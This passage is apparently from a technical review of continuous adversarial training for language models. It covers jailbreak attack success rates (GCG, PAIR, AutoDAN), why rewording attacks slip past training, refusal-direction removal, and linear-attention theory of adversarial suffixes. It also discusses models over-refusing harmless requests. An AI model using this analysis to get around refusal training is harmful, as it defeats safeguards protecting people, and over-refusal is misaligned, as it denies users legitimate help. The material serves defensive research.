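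GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR never succeeded against the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, but the in-context attack succeeded on 17.5% of requests, although the paper's main text describes the model as completely robust to every attack. The adaptive attack succeeded on every request to the original Phi-3-mini and on none of the requests to its CAT and CAPO versions. It also failed on 39 requests to the CAT version of Zephyr, but the paper gives no result for the original Zephyr.

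The paper's bar chart differs from its table in several places. For example, PAIR's success rate on Gemma with CAPO is 12.5% in the table and 0% in the chart. The chart also includes a CAPO version of Mistral that is missing from the table. PAIR succeeded against this model 7.5% of the time, but the model answered only 64% of the Harmless requests.

### What 40 requests can establish

Forty requests are enough to detect a large effect. GCG succeeded on 28 of 40 requests to the original Gemma and on 2 of 40 to the CAT version. If the requests were a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals would be 53% to 83% and 1% to 17%, which do not overlap. For Mistral, the intervals would be 73% to 96% before training and 7% to 33% after. Large drops on several models make chance an even less likely explanation.

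With CAT, PAIR's success rate on Mistral fell from 90% to 77.5%, or from 36 requests to 31. Even if CAT blocked five attacks and let no new ones through, a paired test would give p = 0.0625, so the difference is too small to establish whether CAT gave Mistral any protection against PAIR. The gap between CAT and CAPO against GCG on Gemma is also five requests, which is too small to establish that CAT is better.

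A rate of 0% doesn't mean a model is immune, because with no successes in 40 attempts, the 95% interval still extends to about 9%.

These intervals account only for the choice of requests, not for randomness in the attacks or the training. In the *MixAT* experiments, PAIR's success rate on a single CAT model varied widely from run to run. Training also adds variation, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates, but Xhonneux and colleagues report only one trained model per setting.

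The first 40 requests on a list are also not a random sample. They appear to come from HarmBench's "standard" category, which contains short requests without context. Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on other categories too. Plain requests, with no jailbreak, succeeded 1% of the time in the standard category and 48% in the contextual one, while GCG's success rate rose from 0% to 21%. CAT's results could differ just as much on contextual requests, which the 2024 experiments did not include.

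### Attacks that keep the request and attacks that reword it

CAT's weakest results are all against PAIR. PAIR's success rate stayed at 40% on Phi-3-mini and 77.5% on Mistral, where the other attacks rarely worked. GCG, AutoDAN, the in-context attack and the adaptive attack all add text around the harmful request but keep its wording. PAIR may rewrite the request as a story or a research question that shares few words with the original.

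CAT might therefore train a model to refuse in response to particular wording, even in an unfamiliar context. R2D2 shows a similar pattern on a larger set of requests. The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, using figures from Mazeika and colleagues. TAP is a variant of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once. The human jailbreaks are templates into which the request is inserted.

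| Attack | Keeps the wording | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 97.5% | 10.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Yes | 83.4% | 5.2% |
| PAIR | No | 70.0% | 57.5% |
| TAP | No | 83.0% | 76.5% |

R2D2 was trained on GCG suffixes and CAT on embeddings, but both started from plainly worded requests. Their weakness to PAIR may therefore come more from the starting prompts than from the type of perturbation. The *MixAT* results support this, since adding reworded requests to training eliminated most of PAIR's successes.

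The pattern has exceptions. CAT lowered PAIR's success rate on Zephyr from 87.5% to 10%, and CAPO lowered it on Phi-3-mini from 40% to 0%. Zephyr's perturbation radius was 1.5 times Mistral's, which might have helped, but no experiment tested PAIR across different radii.

CAT was also weak on Mistral in the later ReFAT experiments, where it did no better against PAIR than ordinary refusal training. But on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, PAIR succeeded about half as often with CAT as with refusal training.

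Polite rewording caused fewer problems. Xhonneux and colleagues rewrote the harmful requests politely, in a set called PoliteHarmBench, and used no other attack. CAT lowered the success rate from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral, from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 25% to 10% on Phi-3-mini. With CAPO, Gemma's rate rose from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests. The researchers noticed that the judge had marked several harmful answers as safe, so the true rates may be higher.

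The 2024 paper gives two values for PAIR's success rate against R2D2, 40% in the main text and 60% in the table and chart. Mazeika and colleagues had measured 57.5% on the standard behaviours and 48.0% on all 400 text behaviours. If the true rate is 57.5%, a sample of 40 requests would give 40% or less only about 2% of the time, so 60% is more believable. Whichever value is right, Zephyr with CAT resisted PAIR much better than R2D2 did, while Mistral with CAT did worse than R2D2.

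### Fine-tuning without the attack

In CAT and CAPO, the model sees harmful requests, learns a standard refusal and trains on perturbed embeddings. Any of these might make it more robust, so Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the training without the perturbations. They used both IPO, the loss that CAPO uses, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of an unwanted answer without specifying a preferred one.

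| Model | Training | Change in GCG's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | IPO, no attack | −2.5 points |
| | NPO, no attack | 0 |
| | CAPO | −52.5 points |
| Phi-3-mini | IPO, no attack | +2.5 points |
| | NPO, no attack | −2.5 points |
| | CAPO | −25 points |

Training without the perturbations changed no result by more than one request in 40, so the harmful requests, the refusals and the IPO loss can't by themselves explain CAPO's robustness to GCG. This result also makes it unlikely that GCG suffixes are so fragile that any fine-tuning would disrupt them, since the researchers ran GCG on the models after training.

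The experiment doesn't show that the perturbations have to be adversarial, because the paper includes no test with random shifts of the same size, which might have helped as well. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, random shifts didn't help, but that study measured forgetting, not robustness to jailbreaks. The ablation also left out CAT's own losses, the three larger models and every attack except GCG. In the ReFAT experiments, which fill part of this gap, all three models resisted GCG much better after CAT than after refusal training on the same data.

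### A correlation that rests on four models

To look for a direct link between the two kinds of robustness, Xhonneux and colleagues also trained several versions of Gemma with CAPO and measured the loss on the harmful answer under an embedding attack and under GCG. A higher loss means the harmful answer was less likely under the attack. The two losses were strongly correlated (r = 0.99, p = 0.0075). They concluded that continuous training could be a reliable proxy for training on text attacks, and that embedding attacks might reduce the compute needed for robustness tests.

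These two numbers reveal how many models the correlation covers. The usual test of a correlation between n points uses the statistic

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

which has n − 2 degrees of freedom. With four points, the formula for the two-sided p-value simplifies to

$$p=1-|r|$$

The reported correlation of 0.99 and p-value of 0.0075 are consistent only with four data points. With four points, that p-value corresponds to r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99. With three points it would require a correlation of 0.9999, and with five, about 0.97.

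The plots are consistent with this. The correlation plot colours its models by perturbation radius, and a companion plot lists radii of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. The GCG losses of these four models run from almost 0 to about 14.9, which matches the range of the correlation plot.

With so few points, one extreme model can produce nearly all of the correlation. For example, the hypothetical pairs of losses (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (15, 11) have a correlation of 0.99, but the first three alone have a correlation of zero.

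The real data may have this problem. In the paper's appendix, MMLU scores in this series rise from 0 to about 39% as the GCG loss falls from 14.9 to almost 0. The model that best resisted GCG therefore apparently could no longer answer multiple-choice questions. A broken model gives any particular harmful answer a low probability under both attacks, so its high losses are not evidence that useful robustness carries over.

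The correlation also concerns only GCG, on one small model with one training method. Phi-3-mini trained with CAT resisted embedding attacks within the training radius better than the original model did, but PAIR succeeded just as often against both. An embedding attack might still be a useful first check, but it can't replace tests with reworded requests.

### Informal explanations of the carry-over

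The most common explanation is smoothing. Hu and colleagues describe adversarial training in classification as teaching a model to keep the same label when its input shifts slightly. By analogy, CAT would teach a language model to keep refusing throughout a small region around each harmful prompt. The ablation fits this account, because only training with perturbations gave robustness. But the region is tiny compared with the distance to another token's embedding, and text attacks go far outside it. The in-context attack, which puts 64 examples before the question, still failed against every CAT model. Smoothing around the training prompts could be part of the mechanism, but some further property of the model must extend the refusals to such different prompts.

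A second argument is that embedding attacks are stronger than text attacks, so a model that survives them should also survive text attacks. This argument requires a model that withstands strong embedding attacks, and CAT-trained models do not. CAT's training attack is limited to a small radius, and when Xhonneux and colleagues removed that limit, the attack broke every model they tried it on. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes embedding attacks as considerably more powerful than text attacks, but that claim is about attackers with full access to the model.

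Robustness may also carry over because GCG and CAT's search both try to make a prepared harmful answer more likely. A model that has begun to comply usually continues, so if CAT makes the opening words of that answer hard to elicit, it could block any attack that depends on them. This would help explain why GCG became so much less effective. But a loss that lowers the harmful answer's probability is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness to GCG. NPO without perturbations uses such a loss and gave no protection, while ReFAT resists GCG about as well as CAT without one.

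CAT causes over-refusal, which probably accounts for some of the blocked attacks, but a model that refuses more isn't always more robust. Gemma with CAT answered all the Harmless requests and still resisted GCG, while R2D2 refused more than half of them and remained vulnerable to PAIR.

The remaining explanation concerns the refusal direction, the direction in the model's activations that represents refusal. Many jailbreaks seem to work by suppressing this direction, and ReFAT removes it during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that removing it doubled the vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models tested, which were made by fine-tuning each of three base models four times with different random seeds. If embedding attacks push activations in the same way as jailbreaks, CAT could teach the model to refuse even when the refusal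 signal is weak.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested a related method, latent adversarial training (LAT), on Llama 2 7B. They compared the original chat model with one version trained on embedding perturbations and another trained on hidden-layer perturbations (LAT). They estimated each model's refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then removed that direction from every layer and asked the models 520 harmful questions.

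| Model | Still refused | Variance explained by the main direction | By the second direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding perturbations | 38.1% | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 54% | 20% |

The last two columns show how the activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Embedding training left this difference almost unchanged but made its main direction slightly less dominant. With its refusal direction removed, the model also refused nearly twice as often as the original, which suggests that it relied on that direction less.

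The support for the refusal explanation is limited. The model trained on embeddings refused only 38.1% of the questions once its own refusal direction was removed. That figure overstates how well it resists this kind of attack, because removing the direction estimated from the LAT model lowered its refusal rate further. Abbas and colleagues also used Casper and colleagues' untargeted method instead of CAT, and they didn't test any text jailbreaks.

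The ReFAT experiments included CAT, which resisted GCG better than ordinary refusal training on Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 7B. When the researchers removed the refusal direction, however, CAT held up better than ordinary refusal training on Llama 3, about equally well on Mistral and much worse on Gemma 7B. Robustness to GCG can therefore improve a great deal without making refusal harder to remove this way.

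A single direction may be too simple a measure of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates separate directions for different sets of prompts and finds that one direction does not fully describe refusal. CAT could strengthen parts of the representation that these removal tests miss. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that training can give a model several refusal directions, each able to sustain refusal when others are suppressed, and that jailbreaks failed to suppress all of them at once. It is unknown whether CAT also produces several such directions. Testing this would require removing several directions from a CAT model and from a copy trained on the same data without attacks, then comparing how each responds to text jailbreaks.

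A good explanation must also account for cases where the carry-over fails. In *SecPO*, training on optimised embeddings protected against prompt injection no better than training on fixed attack text, whether the embeddings were scattered through the injected text, placed between sentences or added at the end. Fu and Wang analyse a model simple enough for them to prove how the embedding radius used in training affects robustness to changes in the original input.

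## In-context learning theory as a model of adversarial robustness

Fu and Wang's theory of CAT builds on research that replaces the chat model with a single simplified attention layer. The prompt becomes a short list of solved regression problems, and an attack changes that list. Researchers can calculate exactly what weights training gives this layer, but nobody can do that for a chat model.

### A prompt made of solved examples

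In this toy setting, a task is a hidden weight vector w with d coordinates. An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a random input vector and y = w·x is its label. The prompt contains N examples that share the same w, followed by an unlabelled query x_q, and the model has to predict w·x_q. Every prompt has a new w, so the model has to work out the answer from the examples and can't memorise it.

The prompt enters the model as a matrix with one column per example:

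$$E=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&x_2&\cdots&x_N&x_q\\y_1&y_2&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}$$

An ordinary attention layer compares every pair of columns, turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax), and uses them to mix information between columns. Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores:

$$f(E)=E+W^{PV}E\cdot\frac{E^\top W^{KQ}E}{N}$$

The matrix W^{KQ} determines how the layer compares columns, and W^{PV} determines what it copies between them. The prediction is the number that replaces the 0 in the bottom right corner.

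Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved what such a layer learns. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Λ and trained on unlimited prompts with infinitely small gradient steps. From a suitable starting point, training reaches the lowest possible loss, even though the loss is not convex. On a new prompt with n examples, the trained layer predicts

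$$\hat y=x_q^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i\right),\qquad \Gamma=\left(1+\frac1N\right)\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I$$

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the input's coordinates.

For a small example, let w = (2, −1), let Λ be the identity matrix, and take these four examples:

| x | y | y times x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | 3 | (3, −3) |
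| (−1, 1) | −3 | (3, −3) |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (1, 1) |

The average of the last column is (2, −1), which is w. The match is exact only because the inputs are perfectly balanced, and it would be approximate with random inputs. If the training prompts had 40 examples, Γ is 1.075 times the identity, so for the query (2, 1) the layer predicts 3/1.075 ≈ 2.79, while the right answer is 3. The layer shrinks its predictions slightly because the average is noisy in prompts of limited length.

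This calculation is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from a weight vector of zero. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports experiments in which a trained linear layer and one gradient step gave almost identical predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the layer handles new tasks and unusual queries well, but not context inputs from a different distribution, which is a weakness that matters for attacks. Doubling every input in the table also doubles every label, which leaves w unchanged but quadruples the average, so the prediction rises to 11.2 although the right answer is still 3. In their experiments, larger transformers with softmax handled such shifts better.

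### One unlimited change is enough

A single outlier can shift an average by any amount. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that an attacker who can replace any one example can force the trained layer to make any prediction. The attacker can pair an ordinary input with an extreme label, or any label other than zero with an extreme input. The result holds at every point in training.

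In the example above, an attacker can make the prediction −10 by changing only the last label, from −1 to 17.33, or only the last input, from (−1, −1) to (20.8, 10.4). Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, has a similar weakness.

Anwar and colleagues then attacked eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers trained on prompts of 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs. Changing a single input by gradient search usually brought the prediction close to the attacker's target, but attacks on labels generally had to change several labels.

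Adversarial training, with five gradient steps of attack on each training prompt, improved robustness considerably. Models trained against changes to three examples also resisted changes to seven, especially when the attack altered inputs. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training after ordinary training worked about as well as 500,000 steps of adversarial training from the start. This is encouraging for CAT, which also fine-tunes a trained model. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against label attacks and very little after training against input attacks.

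### A suffix of bounded changes

A jailbreak suffix has many tokens, but each must come from a fixed vocabulary. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, therefore limited the size of each change and allowed more changes. Two of them later developed the theory of CAT.

Their prompt has N clean examples followed by a suffix of M further examples. The suffix examples start out correct, and the attacker may then shift each input by a vector of length at most ε. The labels and the query stay as they are. The robust risk is the expected error under the worst permitted shifts:

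$$R(\theta,M)=\mathbb E\;\max_{\|\delta_1\|,\dots,\|\delta_M\|\le\varepsilon}\;\tfrac12\left(\hat y-w^\top x_q\right)^2$$

In the four-example prompt, suppose the last two examples are the suffix and ε is 0.5. The prediction depends on y₃δ₃ + y₄δ₄, so the most damaging shifts lie along the query's direction, with signs that depend on the labels. These shifts can move the prediction by up to 1.04, from 2.79 to 1.75 or 3.83. Because the shifts are bounded, they can't force an arbitrary answer, but their effects add up as the suffix gets longer.

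Training against this attack is hard to analyse because the worst shifts depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the shifts. Fu and colleagues got round this by replacing the robust risk with an upper bound. They split the prediction error into four parts, one for the clean prompt and three for the effects of the shifts, and bounded the worst case of each part separately. The sum no longer contains a maximisation, so they could apply the method of Zhang and colleagues and solve for the final weights:

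$$W=\left(\Gamma_M\Lambda+\varepsilon^2\psi_M I\right)^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad \psi_M=\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\left(\frac{M}{N+M}\right)^2$$

Here Γ_M is Γ with N + M in place of N, and W replaces Γ⁻¹ in the prediction. When ε is zero, the formula reduces to the one for ordinary training. Otherwise the extra term shrinks the weights, like the penalty in ridge regression, so the attacker's shifts affect the prediction less. The term depends on the suffix's share of the prompt. Anwar and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their GPT-2-style models, where longer prompts helped against a fixed number of altered examples but not against a fixed proportion.

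### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the training suffixes have length M_train and the attacker's have length M_test. The damage is roughly ψ for the test suffix multiplied by the square of the weights. For suffixes that are short compared with N, ψ grows with the square of the suffix length. Once the ridge-like term dominates, the weights are proportional to 1/ψ for the training suffix. The damage therefore scales as M_test²/M_train⁴, or equivalently (√M_test/M_train)⁴.

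The formal bound is

$$R\le O(d)+O\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The bound assumes that both suffix lengths, M_train and M_test, are at most proportional to N and that ε grows as √d. If N and d are fixed and M_train grows as √M_test, the bound stays constant. An attack suffix four times as long then needs a training suffix only twice as long. This would save a lot of computation, because searching for long suffixes during training takes much more memory and time.

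The bound describes growth rates, but its values are too large to guarantee useful predictions. When M_train equals √M_test, the last term is still of order N². The more exact bound from which it is derived never falls below 2tr(Λ), while a model that always outputs 0 has a robust risk of only ½tr(Λ) under any attack.

One example has 20-dimensional inputs, Λ equal to the identity, 40 clean examples, ε² = 20 and an attack on 40 suffix examples. The more exact bound is about 99 after training on suffixes of 6 examples (roughly the square root of 40) and about 40 after training on suffixes of 40. Always answering 0 gives a risk of 10.

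The trained weights come close to that trivial solution. With the same inputs and ε, and a suffix of 10 examples in both training and testing, the ordinarily trained model multiplies the average by 0.70 and the adversarially trained model multiplies it by 0.057. The worst attack can typically move the ordinary model's prediction by about 10, but the adversarially trained model's by only 0.8. However, the examples also have little influence on the adversarially trained model, so its predictions shrink to about 6% of the right answers on average. The ridge-like term is especially strong here because ε is as large as a typical input, which makes the attack far stronger relative to the inputs than CAT's.

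### Suffix lengths in real models

Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model against GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens. This gave 48 attack success rates per model. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. They also used BEAST, an attack that builds its suffix with a beam search.

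The table shows how strongly the ASR correlated with √M_test/M_train:

| Model | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The relationship is clear when training and testing use the same attack, but much weaker for BEAST on Mistral and Llama 3. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on one attack may not generalise well to others. However, it can, since the correlations for GCG were 0.91 and 0.88 when they trained Vicuna and Qwen on BEAST suffixes instead.

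The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻²¹, but they were calculated as if the 48 results were independent, when the results come from only six trained versions of each model, each attacked eight times. A strong correlation also doesn't establish that the exponent is one half, because other ratios that rise with M_test and fall with M_train could correlate with the ASR as well.

A smaller experiment on Vicuna 13B gives a more direct check. The columns show GCG's success rate by the length of the attack suffix:

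| Training suffix | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
| 5 tokens | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 55% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 8% | 7% |

If the ASR depended only on the ratio M_test/M_train, it should be the same for a model trained on 5 tokens and attacked with 20 as for one trained on 20 and attacked with 80. The ASRs are 30% and 6%. The square-root rule instead predicts that the 80-token attack on the second model should have the same ASR as a 5-token attack on the first. Those rates are 6% and 11%, a small difference with 100 requests. The data therefore favour the square-root rule over a linear one. They would also fit the simpler explanation that training on 20 tokens is enough to stop GCG at any length tested, since the ASR in the last row doesn't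 rise with the attack's length.

The practical result is better supported than the exponent. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of both attacks by at least 30% on all five smaller models, even when the attack suffixes were 120 tokens long. On Mistral, GCG succeeded 6% to 11% of the time after this training, compared with 20% to 28% for a released model trained with circuit breakers, another defence. On Llama 3, the two defences performed similarly. The adversarially trained models lost some usefulness, but their win rates against text-davinci-003 stayed close to or above 50%.

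### Robustness that carries over to new tasks

The attacks so far change the examples. Kumano and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, let the attacker change the query instead. They showed that a single linear layer trained adversarially on many classification tasks can be robust on a new task after seeing only clean examples of it. But they proved bounds only on the average margin by which the model is right under attack, which doesn't determine how often it is right. Their theory also allowed features of only two sizes.

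*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) removed these restrictions for a family of tasks with two normally distributed classes. With enough linear layers, an adversarially trained model approaches the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under attack, even one built with advance knowledge of the task. The gap shrinks with more training tasks and more examples per prompt. Ordinary training generally leaves a gap even with unlimited data.

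The best classifier in this setting weights the features by

$$(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where μ contains the average feature values for the positive class, Σ is their covariance, and τ grows with the strength of the attack. As in the solution of Fu and colleagues, defending against the attack adds a multiple of the identity before the inversion.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.04. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 5, because the second feature is weak but reliable. But an attacker can easily cancel such a small signal. Against shifts of length 0.54, τ is 1 and the weights become 0.50 and 0.19, so the classifier relies mainly on the larger signal. This reduces its error under attack from 70% to 31%, but raises its error without an attack from 8% to 14%.

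Kumano proved that this kind of trade-off can persist with unlimited data, and that robust prediction needs more examples in the prompt. To get within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, ordinary prediction may need one example while robust prediction needs a number that grows as √d.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on image classification, using different classes for training and testing:

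| Training | Tiny ImageNet, clean / attacked | Caltech-256, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4% / 27.6% | 78.0% / 23.8% |
| Adversarial | 67.0% / 52.8% | 74.6% / 62.4% |

Robustness therefore carried over to new classes in a model closer to a real transformer. The tasks were still two-way choices between image classes, and the theorems don't cover softmax.

Results conflict on whether deeper models are more robust. Kumano's linear models became more robust with more layers, and Kumano reports the same for those in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025). Anwar and colleagues found no consistent gain from adding layers to their GPT-2-style models. These studies use different tasks and attacks, so they do not establish a general rule about larger language models.

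### How far the analogy goes

Fu and colleagues defend the toy setting by citing experiments by Ahn and co-workers, in which linear-attention models shared properties with ordinary transformers during training. They also point out that the attacks in the toy setting and on language models are similar, because both alter the end of a prompt to make the model misbehave. The GCG experiments add some support, because the theory predicted how robustness would vary with two suffix lengths without referring to language.

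The toy model has no counterpart to harmful content or refusal. Its attacker succeeds by making a numerical prediction less accurate, whereas a jailbreak can produce a fluent and accurate answer to a request the LLM should have refused. The toy model also has only one kind of prompt, so the theory has no utility loss. Fu and colleagues argue that this omission matters little because they study only robustness. It matters more for CAT, because a theory without harmless prompts can't explain over-refusal.

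The suffixes in the toy setting also differ from GCG suffixes. Each toy suffix example starts out correct and keeps its correct label, so if ε were zero, a longer suffix would give the model more good data. A GCG suffix has no helpful original version, and the attacker can use any tokens in the vocabulary. A small radius around a random input represents this freedom poorly, and is closer to CAT's own training attack.

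Anwar and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the single layer behaves like a larger transformer. They took attacks that force the linear layer to give a chosen answer and tried them on GPT-2-style models trained on the same regression tasks. The predictions became much less accurate but did not move to the attacker's target. Large transformers are therefore also sensitive to bad examples, but they probably don't compute their answers with the linear layer's single gradient step. Even large models that differed only in their random seed often had different vulnerabilities. Since the mismatch already appears on linear regression, the theory's exact weights and exponents are unlikely to carry over unchanged to a chat model. The general mechanism, in which training against shifts makes a model less sensitive to them, is more likely to carry over.

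The toy model also lacks an embedding layer, the part of a language model that CAT attacks. Its inputs go straight into the attention layer, so shifting an input is the same as shifting its embedding. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix to separate the two.

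## The theorem about continuous adversarial training

Fu and Wang place an embedding matrix in front of the linear attention layer. They train the model while an attacker shifts the embeddings, then measure its error when an attacker shifts the raw inputs. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on that error, and the bound falls as the training radius ε rises. They write in the abstract of the conference version, *Understanding and Improving Continuous LLM Adversarial Training via In-context Learning Theory*, that this "clearly explains" why CAT protects against jailbreaks made of real tokens.

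The formula behind the theorem shows how training on shifted embeddings can make a model less sensitive to shifted inputs. But the proof has errors, and the theorem's upper bound on the model's error under attack can fall while the true error rises.

### A linear model with an embedding layer

The task is still to predict the label of a query x_q from N solved examples that share a hidden weight vector w. Every input now passes through an embedding matrix W before it reaches the attention layer, while the labels go in unchanged:

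$$\begin{pmatrix}Wx_1&\cdots&Wx_N&Wx_q\\y_1&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Training adjusts W together with the attention weights. The two theorems use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d₀ and d | The number of coordinates in an input and in its embedding |
| N | The number of solved examples in the prompt |
| Λ | The covariance matrix of the inputs, with tr(Λ) the sum of their variances |
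| Γ | The matrix (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)I, already familiar from ordinary training |
| ε | The greatest length of a shift to an embedding during training |
| ρ | The greatest length of a shift to an input during testing |
| M | The number of examples whose inputs the attacker may shift during testing |
| σ₁, …, σ_d | The singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions |
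| σ_min | The smallest of these singular values |

The training attack, which represents CAT's search, adds a vector of length at most ε to the embedding of each of the N examples, so the layer receives Wxᵢ + δᵢ. The test attack, which represents a jailbreak suffix, shifts only the last M inputs, each by at most ρ, so the layer receives W(xᵢ + δᵢ) for those inputs. Neither attack changes the labels or the query. The M altered examples are part of the N here, whereas in the earlier suffix attack they were added to N clean ones.

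The question is how the robust risk under the test attack depends on ε, which limits shifts of a different kind.

### A surrogate for the training loss

As in the earlier theorem about suffix lengths, the proof replaces the true training loss with an upper bound that has a simple formula. The attention layer both compares an example's embedding with the query and copies information from it, so shifting the embedding can change the prediction through the comparison, the copying or both at once. The bound has one part for each of these three effects and a fourth for the error on the clean prompt.

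The proof bounds the worst case of each of the four parts separately. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, so adding the four bounds with the right coefficients gives a surrogate loss that is at least as large as the true loss.

Two of the parts then disappear. They contain the weights that copy embedding coordinates into the prediction. These weights start at zero under the paper's assumptions, and they stay there because their gradients average to zero: the hidden vector w is as likely as −w, and the two cancel. The model that remains predicts

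$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(Wx_i)^\top q$$

Here q is a vector that the attention layer computes from the query and compares with each example's embedding. The surrogate loss becomes

$$\tilde L=2\,\mathbb E\left(\hat y-w^\top x_q\right)^2+2\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,\mathbb E\|q\|^2$$

The first term is the clean error. The second penalises a long q, because shifting an embedding by δᵢ changes the prediction by yᵢδᵢ·q/N. The same shift has less effect when q is shorter. Embedding attacks during training therefore act like a ridge penalty that grows with the square of ε.

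The surrogate is a loose bound. When ε is zero, it is four times the true loss, though this constant factor does not change where the minimum is. The surrogate is better judged by whether minimising it also gives a low true loss, which it does in the worked case below.

### Theorem 1 and the optimal predictor

Theorem 1 gives the attention weights that minimise the surrogate. The resulting model predicts

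$$\hat y=\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_ix_i\right)^{\!\top}B\,x_q,\qquad B=W^\top\left(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\right)^{-1}W\Lambda$$

The average in brackets is the same summary of the examples as in the layer without an embedding matrix. The matrix B determines how strongly the prediction depends on this average.

If ε is zero and W is invertible, W cancels out because the attention weights can undo any invertible embedding. B then equals Γ⁻¹, the solution that Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary training. When there is an attack, W matters because a shift of fixed length is larger relative to a shorter embedding.

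The simplest case has four independent input coordinates with variance 1, so Λ is the identity and d = d₀ = 4. Let N = 40 and W = sI, which multiplies every input by s. Then Γ is 1.125 times the identity, and B multiplies the average by a single number:

$$c=\frac{s^2}{1.125\,s^2+4\varepsilon^2}$$

With s = 1, c is 0.889 for ε = 0, 0.471 for ε = 0.5 and 0.195 for ε = 1. The clean risk, which is half the expected squared error without an attack, is

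$$2\left(1.125\,c^2-2c+1\right)$$

It rises from 0.22 to 0.62 and then to 1.31. A model that always answers 0 has a risk of 2.

Adversarial training shrinks an attack's effect on the prediction by the same factor as the part of the prediction that carries the right answer. Suppose the attacker may shift ten of the 40 inputs by up to 1 each. The typical change to the prediction (its root mean square) falls from 0.73 with ordinary training to 0.16 with ε = 1, and the part that carries the right answer falls from 1.78 to 0.39. The attack can therefore move the prediction by about 41% of that part, whatever the value of ε.

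The values of s and ε affect c only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves c unchanged. This supports the practice of setting CAT's radius as a fraction of the average embedding length.

For ε = 0.5, minimising the surrogate gives c = 0.471. The true training loss at this c is roughly 1.6, within a few per cent of the lowest value that any c achieves. Although the surrogate is loose, it is a reasonable stand-in for the true loss here.

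### Where the training gives a real advantage

The signal and the attack shrink together in this example only because the inputs vary equally in all four directions. When inputs vary more in some directions than in others, training on embedding attacks can make the model much more robust with little loss of accuracy.

Take two input coordinates with variances 1 and 0.1, let W be the identity, and make the prompt long enough for sampling noise to be negligible. The ordinary model multiplies the second coordinate of the average by 10 to make up for its small variance, so small shifts of that coordinate have a large effect. Training with ε = 0.3 changes the multipliers as follows:

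| | Ordinary training | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for the first coordinate | 1 | 0.91 |
| Multiplier for the second coordinate | 10 | 0.92 |
| Typical length of Bx_q | 3.32 | 0.96 |
| Clean risk | 0 | 0.045 |

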